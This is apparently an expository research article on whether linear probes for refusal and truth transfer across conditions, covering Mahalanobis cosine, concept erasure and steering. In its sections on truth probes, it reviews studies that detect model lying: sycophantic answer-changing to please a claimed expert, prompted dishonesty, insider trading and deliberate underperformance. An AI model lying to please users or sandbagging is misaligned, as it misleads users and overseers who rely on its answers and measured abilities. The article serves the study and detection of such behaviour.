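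For each pair of datasets within a domain, they tested how well a probe trained on the source classified the target. They split the target data in half. They used one half to train a reference probe, compute the covariance and calculate the Mahalanobis cosine between the source and reference probes, and the other half to measure the source probe's AUROC. They then fitted a straight line through all pairs and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variance in AUROC that the line accounts for.

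| Model and layer | Datasets | $R^2$, Mahalanobis cosine | $R^2$, ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 19 | Truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

At layers 20, 50 and 65 of the largest model, the values were between 0.96 and 0.99 on the truthfulness data. The ordinary cosine did worse in every setting. It barely predicted transfer on the benchmarks, which range from film reviews to common-sense reasoning.

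When Ying and colleagues dropped the off-diagonal entries of the covariance and kept only each coordinate's variance, $R^2$ on the benchmarks fell from 0.936 to 0.002. Standardising, which rescales each coordinate separately, is therefore no substitute for the full weighting. A common method of stabilising covariance estimates from small samples made almost no difference.

### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

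The explanation runs through the source probe's signal-to-noise ratio in the target condition,

$$s=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_W w}}$$

where $\delta$ is the target's mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ its within-class covariance. This is the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class. If the scores in each class are normal, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean $w\cdot\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma_W w$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

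$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Now let the reference probe be the target's Fisher vector, $r=\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$, and let $z$ be its signal-to-noise ratio, the highest that any probe can reach. With equally common decisions, the earlier formula for the Fisher vector's activation pattern becomes $\Sigma r=(1+z^2/4)\,\delta$. Substituting this into the definition of the Mahalanobis cosine gives

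$$\cos_\Sigma(w,r)=\frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}\quad\text{as } z \text{ grows}$$

If the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.5 and the target's classes are far apart, then $s^2/(4+s^2)=0.25$. This gives $s^2=4/3$, so $s$ is about 1.15 and the AUROC is $\Phi(0.82)$, or about 0.79.

| Mahalanobis cosine | $s$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.15 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
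| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 2.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 4.13 | 0.998 |

From 0 to 0.75, each increase of 0.25 in the cosine adds about 0.15 to the AUROC. Both quantities are S-shaped functions of $s$ that level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other cancels most of the curvature. Above 0.75, the line flattens as the AUROC approaches its maximum of 1. The slope near zero is $1/\sqrt\pi$, or about 0.56, and the slopes fitted to the real data were mostly slightly lower. The real scores were only roughly normal, but in simulations the relationship also held for distributions chosen to violate normality.

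When the classes are very far apart, the reference probe gives nearly the same score to every positive example and a different, nearly constant score to every negative one. Its scores then carry the same information as the labels, so the limiting formula, $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$, is the correlation between the source probe's scores and the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine and the transfer AUROC therefore both measure how well the source probe separates the target's classes, which makes a high $R^2$ between them less surprising.

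The Mahalanobis cosine has limited practical value as a forecast of transfer because the reference probe needs labelled data from the target condition, and a researcher who has those labels can compute the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that methods for finding a reference direction without labels might remove this requirement, but they did not test any. The better reason to report the Mahalanobis cosine is that it gives the similarity between two probes a definite meaning, which the ordinary cosine lacks.

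### Where the relationship breaks down

Ying and colleagues identify four circumstances in which the line fails, and a study of refusals could easily run into any of them.

Replacing the total covariance with the within-class covariance makes the Mahalanobis cosine exactly $s/z$. This ratio no longer levels off as $s$ grows, so the AUROC becomes an S-shaped function of the ratio, and $R^2$ on the main data fell from 0.98 to 0.83.

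The theorem also assumes that the reference is close to the Fisher vector. Logistic-regression probes were close enough, but replacing the reference with a mean difference lowered $R^2$ to 0.79.

When class separation $z$ is weak, the line relating AUROC to the Mahalanobis cosine differs between targets. Its slope near a cosine of zero is about 0.25 when $z=1$, 0.40 when $z=2$ and 0.47 when $z=3$. In synthetic data with $z$ between 0.1 and 2, points from each target fell on a tight line, but a single line through all of them had an $R^2$ of only 0.67. In the earlier two-dimensional example with opposite noise correlations, probe A's Mahalanobis cosine with probe B, on B's data, is 0.44. The limiting formula would predict an AUROC of about 0.75, but $z$ is only 1.67 and the actual AUROC is 0.66.

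Ying and colleagues report that $z$ exceeded 20 in every dataset they used. They calculated it on the same half of the data that trained the reference probe, which probably overstates the separation. In the largest model, activations have 8,192 coordinates, while each training half had at most about 4,000 examples, so some direction would separate those examples almost perfectly whatever their labels. The probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 on their own datasets, but that AUROC requires a $z$ of only about 2.3. On fresh activations, the cosines could be lower and the slopes could differ between targets.

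Imbalance between the decisions makes the Mahalanobis cosine smaller without changing the AUROC. If a share $p$ of the examples are positive, the factor of 1/4 in the formula becomes $p(1-p)$. For example, the probe with $s=1.15$ and an AUROC of 0.79 has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.5 in a condition where the model refuses half the prompts, but 0.16 where it refuses 2% of them. A researcher can avoid this by giving both decisions equal weight when computing the covariance.

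### The transfer matrix

With several conditions, the researcher trains one probe per condition and tests each on held-out examples from every condition, which gives a square table of results. As with the noise ceilings, all versions of a request must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data.

To see how to read the table, suppose activations have two coordinates with independent noise of standard deviation 1. In condition A, the decision shifts activations by $(1,2)$, perhaps because refused prompts also differ in topic. In condition B, it shifts them by $(1,0)$. Because the noise is equal and uncorrelated, the mean difference and the Fisher vector are the same, so each condition has only one probe to consider.

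| Probe trained in | AUROC in A | AUROC in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The ordinary cosine between the probes is 0.45 in either order, but transfer is much better from B to A than from A to B. Probe A relies mostly on the second coordinate, which is pure noise in B. Probe B uses only the first coordinate, which separates the decisions equally well in both conditions. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0.60 with A's covariance and 0.49 with B's, so it reflects some of the asymmetry.

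Each entry should be compared with the diagonal entry in its own column. Probe B scores 0.76 in A, while A's own probe scores 0.94, because probe B ignores the second coordinate. Probe B's AUROC does not drop when it moves from B to A, so comparing along the row would not show how much information it misses in A. If the values in a column are all low, that may only mean that the decision is hard to read in that condition with any probe.

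### Transfer between mean differences

For mean-difference probes, the ordinary cosine has its own formula for transfer. *How are linear representations learned?* calls the cosine between two conditions' mean differences, $\alpha$, the "abstraction score", and notes that it is equivalent to the parallelism score from neuroscience. As in the example of squares and circles, a unit-length probe from A separates B's average scores by $\alpha\|u_B\|$, where $u_B$ is B's mean difference. A threshold halfway between them is $\alpha\|u_B\|/2$ from each. If the scores are normal, the error rate in B is therefore about

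$$P_{A\to B}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|u_B\|}{2\sigma_B}\right)$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of B's scores within a class, along A's probe.

The abstraction score is the same in both directions, but $\|u_B\|$ and $\sigma_B$ depend on which condition is the target. In the example above, the error rate is 41% from A to B and 31% from B to A, entirely because the decision shifts activations further in A. A study that reports only $\alpha$ omits these two target-specific quantities, which also determine transfer.

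The paper also offers a reason why $\alpha$ might settle at an intermediate value. Write the mean differences as $u_A=m+q$ and $u_B=m-q$, where $m$ is the part of the decision's effect that the conditions share and $q$, orthogonal to it, is the part that reverses between them. Then

$$\alpha=\frac{\|m\|^2-\|q\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|q\|^2}=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{\|q\|^2}{\|m\|^2}$$

This is the formula for a reversed answer word in another notation. An abstraction score of 0.6 means that the squared length of the reversing part is a quarter of that of the shared part.

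For a two-layer linear network, under simplifying assumptions about the data and the final weights, the paper shows that $\nu$ ends training at $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ describes the inputs and $\nu_y$ the training targets. If the decision moves the inputs in orthogonal directions in the two conditions, $\nu_x=1$. With $\nu_y=0.04$, the network then ends with $\nu=0.2$ and an abstraction score of 0.67. The score reaches 1 only if the reversing part is absent from either the inputs or the targets.

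A language model is very different from this setting, so the formula can't predict a particular cosine, but it suggests that a partly shared direction can be a stable result of training. The paper also proves that two common nonlinear functions inside networks lower the abstraction score, and it reports evidence for this effect in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3. How similar two conditions appear could therefore depend on whether activations are read just before or just after such a function.

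### Thresholds and below-chance transfer

The error formula places the threshold at B's midpoint. A probe transferred from A with its original threshold can do much worse. Suppose refused prompts score 2 on average in A and answered ones −2, with a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 0 classifies about 98% correctly. A persona prompt in B moves every activation by the same vector, which adds 4 to every score. The averages become 6 and 2, and the probe classifies almost every prompt as refused. If the two decisions are equally common, its accuracy is about 51%. Its AUROC is still 0.998, because a constant shift doesn't affect it.

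AUROC is the relevant result for testing whether the conditions share a direction. The lost accuracy only shows that the persona shifts activations along the probe direction, but it is a real failure for a monitor that has to raise an alarm at a fixed score. Resetting the threshold takes a few labelled examples from B, or just the average score in B if the decisions there are about equally common. Reporting both AUROC and accuracy lets readers tell whether the threshold moved or the direction changed.

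When the AUROC is well below 0.5, $s$ is negative, so the target's mean difference points partly against the probe direction. An AUROC of 0.1 is as strong a sign of a relationship as 0.9, because reversing the probe's sign turns one into the other. Treating such a result as a failure to transfer, or averaging it with high AUROCs from other conditions to get something near 0.5, hides that relationship.

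Small departures from 0.5 need more caution. With 50 refused and 50 answered prompts, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.06, so a value of 0.45 could easily arise by chance.

A true reversal can come from inconsistent label coding, a reversed answer word or the choice of prompts, so it doesn't show that the model represents the decision itself with the opposite sign. For example, if the model refuses most medical requests in A and answers most of them in B, a probe trained on A that has learned the topic will rank B's decisions backwards. Computing the AUROC separately within medical and non-medical requests tests this explanation. If it rises above 0.5 in both groups, topic produced the reversal, and the probe also contains some information about the decision that transfers in the right direction.

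## What high and low similarity leave open

Like reversed transfer, most patterns of cosine and transfer have several possible explanations. The table lists the main ones and the evidence that would favour each.

| Cosine | Possible explanation | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Sampling noise | Probes from separate samples of one condition also have a low cosine |
| Low | Different covariances | The mean differences have a high cosine, but the weight vectors don't |
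| Low | Several readable copies of one signal | Each probe works in the other condition despite its different direction |
| Low | Separate representations | Ceilings are high, mean differences are nearly orthogonal, and probes trained on many conditions are at chance in a new one |
| Middling | One direction plus noise | Correcting for the ceilings brings the cosine close to 1 |
| Middling | Separate decisions plus a shared answer word | Counterbalancing the word brings the cosine close to 0 |
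| Middling | A shared part beside condition-specific parts | Transfer to a new condition improves with the number of training conditions |
| High | One decision variable | Erasing the pooled label makes the decision unreadable within every condition |
| High | A shared confound | The probe fails once the researcher varies the confound |
| High | A large shared part that hides smaller specific ones | The decision stays readable within conditions after pooled erasure |
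| High | Agreement only where activations hardly vary | The Mahalanobis cosine is low |

### Low similarity

The noise ceiling tests for sampling noise. Comparing mean differences tests for the effect of covariance, which in the earlier example gave two Fisher vectors a cosine of 0.22. Redundancy is harder to rule out. A model may carry one signal along many directions, and each probe may pick up a different mixture of them.

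In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found this kind of redundancy using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier, removes the component of every vector along the classifier's weights, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. Each new weight vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On vectors for words with male and female associations, the first classifier was 100% accurate, and accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Two probes can therefore predict the same label from the same data even when the cosine between their weight vectors is zero.

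The number of INLP rounds can exceed the number of copies, though. In condition A of the earlier example of correlated noise, the decision moves activations along $(1,0)$ and the Fisher vector is $(1,-0.8)$. INLP removes the Fisher direction and trains on the remaining one, $(0.8,1)$, which still has an AUROC of 0.63 because it isn't orthogonal to the mean difference. INLP would therefore find two directions for a decision that uses one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on the class averages protects a label about as well as many INLP rounds. It also finds that replacing the rounds after the eighth with random projections works about as well.

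Retraining a probe in each condition can itself make the probes differ. In the game studied in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The paper trained probes on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals under 14 system prompts. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the training labels don't distinguish a probe that reads one from a probe that reads the other. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the true bit, while one fixed probe from a reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same activations, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. A low cosine between two such probes wouldn't show that the prompt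 had changed how the model represents the bit.

Low transfer can also mean that the target label is hard to read with any linear probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* attributes failures on harder tasks to activations for true and false statements remaining entangled. Under one instruction, a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on the task it was trained on. Transfer also depends on the instruction, since asking the model to assess truth noticeably improved transfer from arithmetic to factual statements.

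### High similarity

If two conditions share an answer word, their probe directions can have a cosine of 1 even when the activations contain no other information about the decision. Even without a confound, conditions with a high cosine can also have condition-specific signals. Suppose each condition's mean difference has a shared part of length 6 and a specific part of length 2, all orthogonal, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The cosine between conditions is 36/40, or 0.9, but a probe that used only the specific part would still have an AUROC of 0.92 in its own condition.

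Probes for unrelated features can also have similar weights. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this is compatible with accurate linear probes, because each probe vector only has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions in which *other* features move activations. To see how, let two independent features $z_1$ and $z_2$ produce the activation

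$$h = z_1(3,0,1,0)+z_2(3,0,0,1)$$

The probes $(0,3,1,0)$ and $(0,3,0,1)$ return exactly $z_1$ and $z_2$. Their cosine is 0.9, but only because both put a large weight on the second coordinate, which never varies. The shortest probes that read the same two features exactly are $(3,0,10,-9)/19$ and $(3,0,-9,10)/19$, and their cosine is −0.9. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0 for both pairs, as it should be for independent features. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the first pair, because a length penalty discourages weights on coordinates that never vary, but the example shows that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes read the same thing.

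Similar vectors can also have different effects. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In one Llama model, 4,616 pairs of vectors from different prompt templates had a cosine similarity above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 0.40. Across the models, cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variance in transfer beyond what the task explained.

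### Are truth directions orthogonal across tasks?

Researchers have argued most about these alternatives in work on truth probes. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that a probe trained on one dataset, TruthfulQA, could perform close to chance on others. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric explanation in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and labelled each answer correct or incorrect. They then trained a logistic-regression probe for each dataset on activations from the end of the answer.

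Azizian and colleagues found that in Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine between probes was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. It exceeded 0.7 for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, which also transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so the cosine accounted for 35% of the variance in transfer. They also trained sparse probes, which give most coordinates zero weight. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the coordinates with nonzero weight overlapped. They concluded that models probably have several irreconcilable geometries of truth.

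The transfer failures are good evidence that a probe trained on one task is an unreliable detector in another, but weaker evidence that the tasks have separate representations. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and estimation error alone could push probes for the same direction that far apart. The researchers also tuned the penalty by cross-validation on each training set, which can rotate the weight vectors by different amounts. Redundancy is a bigger problem for sparse probes, which keep only some of the coordinates that carry the same information. Two sparse probes for the same task might also share few coordinates, so the natural baseline is the overlap between probes trained on separate samples of that task.

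The label "incorrect" may also cover different kinds of errors in different conditions. A model can get an arithmetic question wrong by miscalculating and a biology question wrong because it never learned the fact. A probe for correctness could detect signs of either problem without detecting whether the model represents its answer as true.

### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026) argues that low similarity between probes doesn't rule out a general truth direction. It proposes that general directions coexist with directions that only some domains share and others that work in a single domain, and that a probe trained on one domain may combine all of these.

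The team built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The first four contain about 1,200 statements each. For a sixth dataset, on sycophantic lying, the model first answered science and mathematics questions without context. The researchers then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model changed its answer to match the user's, the reply counted as a lie. In a seventh dataset, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so *true* statements count as lies. The team added three published benchmarks on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in role-play.

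At layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another. For example, the probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. The truth probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, and the probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on all domains together did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe.

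The score of 0.28 probably comes from the way the labels are defined. In the expectation-inverted data, the honest statements are exactly the false ones, so a probe trained there to detect honesty is also trained to detect falsehood. If it relies partly on literal truth, it will tend to rank ordinary true statements below false ones. A score that far below chance suggests that the two conditions share some information about literal truth.

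*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar case. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on the HaluEval dataset, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.08. The paper interprets this as a direction that is present but points elsewhere. But a score of 0.18 indicates a reversed relationship, which the near-zero cosine does not show.

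Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to be part of the reason that sycophancy differs from the factual domains. Probes trained on the factual domains reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the corresponding loss of similarity appeared only with a much stronger regularisation penalty, so the finding depends partly on how the researchers trained the probes.

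The low transfer also doesn't show that separate components produce the two signals, because two conditions can share components without sharing a direction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the heads that ranked highest for sycophancy also ranked highest for distinguishing true from false statements. Agreement with opinions involved many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly orthogonal to the factual one, with absolute cosines below 0.14.

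### What joint training can show

The joint probe's success shows that some direction separates honest from dishonest examples in every domain. The paper calls this a domain-general truth direction, which is accurate under its definition, since it defines truth directions only by what a probe can read. The result doesn't show that the model has one truth variable that the separate probes missed.

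Suppose the mean difference is $(1,0)$ in condition A and $(0,1)$ in condition B. The vector $(1,1)$ separates the decisions in both, and its cosine with each mean difference is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. Joint training would find this vector although the conditions share nothing. With $K$ orthogonal mean differences $u_1,\dots,u_K$ of length 1, the sum has a dot product of 1 with each and a length of $\sqrt K$, so

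$$\cos\left(u_1+\dots+u_K,\;u_j\right)=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}$$

With ten conditions, the cosine between the joint probe and each separate probe can be 0.32 even when the conditions share no common direction. That is about twenty times the standard deviation of cosines between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence of a common direction.

When the separate probes are near-perfect, the joint probe can also classify well, even if their directions are orthogonal. If the noise is equal in every direction, the joint probe's signal-to-noise ratio in each condition is then $1/\sqrt K$ times that of the condition's own probe. For example, if a condition's own probe separates the class averages by 10 standard deviations, the sum of ten orthogonal directions separates them by 3.2, which still gives an AUROC of 0.99.

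Joint training can succeed even when the directions are partly opposed. For two mean differences with cosine $\alpha$, the sum of the corresponding unit vectors has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\alpha}{2}}$$

with each. If $\alpha=-0.5$, this cosine is 0.5. A separation of 8 standard deviations then falls to 4, for an AUROC of 0.998. With enough separation, only directly opposite mean differences make a joint probe impossible. The joint probe's success on expectation-inverted lying therefore shows that the model doesn't represent literal truth identically under the dishonest prompt and nothing else relevant. It doesn't show that the model has a single variable for honesty.

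Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven tasks gave about the same performance as adding the separately trained weight vectors. This fits the counterexample. They also took it as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, reasoning that overlapping vectors would interfere when added. But adding identical vectors just gives a longer vector in the same direction, so the result would also fit a shared direction.

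### Telling a sum from a single variable

Testing the joint probe on a held-out condition is more informative. If all the mean differences are orthogonal, the sum of those from the training conditions has no component along the held-out one, so the AUROC stays at 0.5 no matter how many conditions the researcher adds to the training set. If the conditions share a component, averaging over more of them makes it stand out, because the components specific to each condition partly cancel.

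Recovering a shared direction by averaging can take many conditions. For example, if each condition's mean difference has a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length 5, with the specific parts orthogonal to each other and to the shared part, the cosine between any two conditions is only 0.04. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a probe from one condition has an AUROC of 0.61 in a new one. The average of six conditions reaches 0.73, and the average of forty reaches 0.87, close to the limit of 0.92 for the shared part alone.

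Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task was held out. Even the best linear combination of the six probes, chosen using labels from the seventh task, fell short of that task's own probe. They take this as direct evidence of orthogonality, but the example above would give the same result. Equal weights are already the best combination there, and the new condition's full direction lies outside the span of the others because it has its own specific part. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* as evidence that training on more than 40 diverse datasets achieves robust transfer. A small shared part could explain both results. The spectrum study's own joint probe is less useful here because its training data included every domain it was tested on.

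Truth directions from two conditions cannot show on their own whether a model has a general truth variable. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* computes truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, then takes their sum as a general direction and their difference as a polarity direction. Any two vectors have a sum and a difference, and these are orthogonal whenever the vectors are equally long. A third kind of statement provides better evidence. True and false numerical comparisons separated only along the general direction, and Bürger and colleagues give this as a reason for describing the data with those two directions instead of separate affirmative and negated ones.

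The new condition must also differ from the training conditions in its confounds, including the answer word.

Concept erasure provides another test. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when the classes have the same average activation. It also gives the smallest change that makes the averages equal. For a binary label with mean difference $\delta$, average activation $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the method replaces each activation $h$ with

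$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction is the Fisher probe's score, scaled so that the class averages differ by 1. LEACE measures activations along the Fisher vector and subtracts along the mean difference. It removes a single direction, while INLP may take dozens of rounds because it projects out the probe weights. Neither method guarantees that a nonlinear classifier can't recover the concept. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP.

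A researcher can test for a single variable by pooling equal numbers of refused and answered prompts from each condition, erasing the refusal label once, and then training new probes within each condition. If the mean difference is the same in every condition, no linear information about refusal remains. In the example with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and equal, uncorrelated noise, the pooled mean difference is $(0.5,0.5)$. Removing that direction leaves mean differences of $(0.5,-0.5)$ in A and $(-0.5,0.5)$ in B, so a linear probe trained on the pooled data can no longer predict refusal, but probes trained within each condition still can.

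Information about a label often survives within groups in this way. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to image embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of face attributes. In every model, they could still detect the erased attribute among images that shared the other attribute. Among chest X-rays with the same diagnosis, they could still detect whether the patient had a chest tube. A researcher who checks only the pooled data could therefore wrongly conclude that one direction carried all the linear information.

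Pooled erasure can distinguish a single common direction from other cases, but it can't distinguish a sum of separate signals from a shared component combined with condition-specific ones. For example, the mean differences $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,2)$ share their first coordinate, but pooled erasure leaves $(0,1,-1)$ and $(0,-1,1)$, which are opposite to each other, as they would be for two separate signals. Only testing on new conditions can distinguish these two explanations.

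### Erasing truth one level at a time

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses both methods to look for directions of different generality. Its "Stratified INLP" first trains probes on all domains together, removing each probe's direction before training the next. The first five probes, which were mutually orthogonal, had high accuracy across domains. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading. The team then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and ran INLP separately on each domain. Most of the resulting probes worked in their own domain but were near chance in the others.

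The domain-specific probes are good evidence that some readable information does not transfer between domains, but it is less certain that this information concerns truth. A language model generated most of the statements, and the paper acknowledges that this may have introduced spurious features. Such features could distinguish true from false statements in one domain without reflecting how the probed model represents truth. Each general probe, like any joint probe, could be a sum of separate signals, and redundancy among those signals would let INLP find several such sums. The number of directions at each level is also uncertain because the paper's text and figure captions give different counts.

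The evidence for partly shared directions comes from an experiment with LEACE. The team erased the label for one of the five kinds of truth, retrained the probes and tested them on every domain. Probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own data, so they didn't need the erased direction. But they now transferred to only some domains, and which ones depended on the domain the team had erased. A single truth variable wouldn't easily explain this. If each domain had its own separate direction, the probes wouldn't have transferred even before the erasure. When the team fitted a simplified model to the transfer scores from before and after erasure, the model assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains.

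Perfect performance after erasure doesn't show that the conditions share little. Suppose the mean differences in A and B are again $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,2)$, with equal, uncorrelated noise. Erasing the label in A removes the component along $(1,2,0)$ and changes B's mean difference to $(0.8,-0.4,2)$, which is only 2% shorter. B's probe would lose little accuracy, even though the first coordinate contributes equally to both original mean differences.

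### Steering with general and specific directions

Finally, the team steered Llama-8B with directions from Stratified INLP: one general direction and one for each of 14 domains, some from earlier studies. They added each direction at layer 15 while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07.

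The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Steering mostly changed the model's confidence and did not reliably change which answer it preferred. The paper describes these effects as modest and notes that a test of factual knowledge suits the specific directions, most of which came from factual data, while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference more than the general one did.

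The paper offers one explanation in which the general direction is a superposition of specific directions, and only the specific ones affect the model's output. This is the sum from the counterexample. The steering experiment doesn't test it, because INLP makes the specific directions orthogonal to the general one, so the general direction cannot be a sum of the specific directions the team used. A direct test would train a probe in each domain before any erasure, steer with each probe and with their sum, and compare the results with steering with the joint probe.

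## Whether the model uses the direction the probe found

A probe can classify a decision almost perfectly even if adding its weight vector to the model's activations barely changes that decision. The explanation involves a third vector, the direction that later layers read from, in addition to the weight vector and the mean difference.

### Three vectors

Let $w$ be the probe's weight vector, $\delta$ the mean difference and $u$ the direction from which later layers read. Suppose that these layers compute the linear output $y = u\cdot h$, and that a higher $y$ makes refusal more likely. Steering adds a unit vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$, which changes the output by

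$$u\cdot(h+\alpha v)-u\cdot h=\alpha\,(u\cdot v)$$

The effect depends on the angle between $v$ and $u$. How well $v$ separates the decisions doesn't enter into it.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean difference was $(1,0)$ in both conditions, and opposite noise correlations gave Fisher probes proportional to $(1,-0.8)$ in A and $(1,0.8)$ in B. Now let $u$, the direction later layers read, be $(1,0.5)$ in both conditions. Each probe has length $\sqrt{1.64}\approx1.28$, so a unit step along A's probe changes the output by $(1-0.4)/1.28\approx0.47$, and a unit step along B's changes it by $(1+0.4)/1.28\approx1.09$. A unit step along the mean difference changes it by 1. Steering each condition with its own probe would have more than twice the effect in B, and the probes' cosine is only 0.22, even though $u$ is the same in both conditions.

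Ablation removes the component along $v$, replacing $h$ with $h-(v\cdot h)v$. Before ablation, the average output differs between refused and answered prompts by $u\cdot\delta$. Ablation reduces this gap by $(v\cdot\delta)(u\cdot v)$, so the share it removes is

$$\frac{(v\cdot\delta)(u\cdot v)}{u\cdot\delta}$$

| Direction | Output change per unit step | Share of the decision's effect that ablation removes |
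|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, $(1,0)$ | 1 | 100% |
| A's probe, $(1,-0.8)$ | 0.47 | 37% |
| B's probe, $(1,0.8)$ | 1.09 | 85% |
| Direction later layers read, $(1,0.5)$ | 1.12 | 100% |
| Orthogonal to the mean difference, $(0,1)$ | 0.5 | 0% |

A step along $(0,1)$ changes the output more than a step along A's probe, although refused and answered prompts have the same average second coordinate. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the decision normally moves activations along the steering vector. Ablation does test this, because removing a component that doesn't vary with the decision leaves the gap between refused and answered prompts unchanged.

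The probe finds $u$ in one idealised case, where the labels are the model's own decisions and the probability of refusal given the activation $h$ is $1/(1+e^{-(u\cdot h+b)})$. Logistic regression fits this formula, so with enough data and no penalty it returns a vector proportional to $u$. If the activations are also normally distributed, the mean difference is proportional to $\Sigma u$, the activation pattern of that probe. Steering along the probe then has a larger effect per unit length than steering along the mean difference.

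The two-dimensional example falls outside this case because its activation is only a noisy copy of a decision that also reaches the output by other routes, such as activations at earlier tokens. Many real studies fall outside it too. Their labels may describe the text instead of the model's decision, or the studies may have too few examples to determine the weights.

### From the probe to the mean difference

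In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested how well the same vectors work for reading and for steering. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two concepts: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. For each, they computed the penalised Fisher vector $w_\lambda$ from earlier at 13 values of the penalty $\lambda$, plus the mean difference as the end point. They reported $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

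Almost any vector has a large effect at a high enough strength, so Sadeghi and Becker compared each direction at the strength that produced the same small side effect. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 unrelated sentences.

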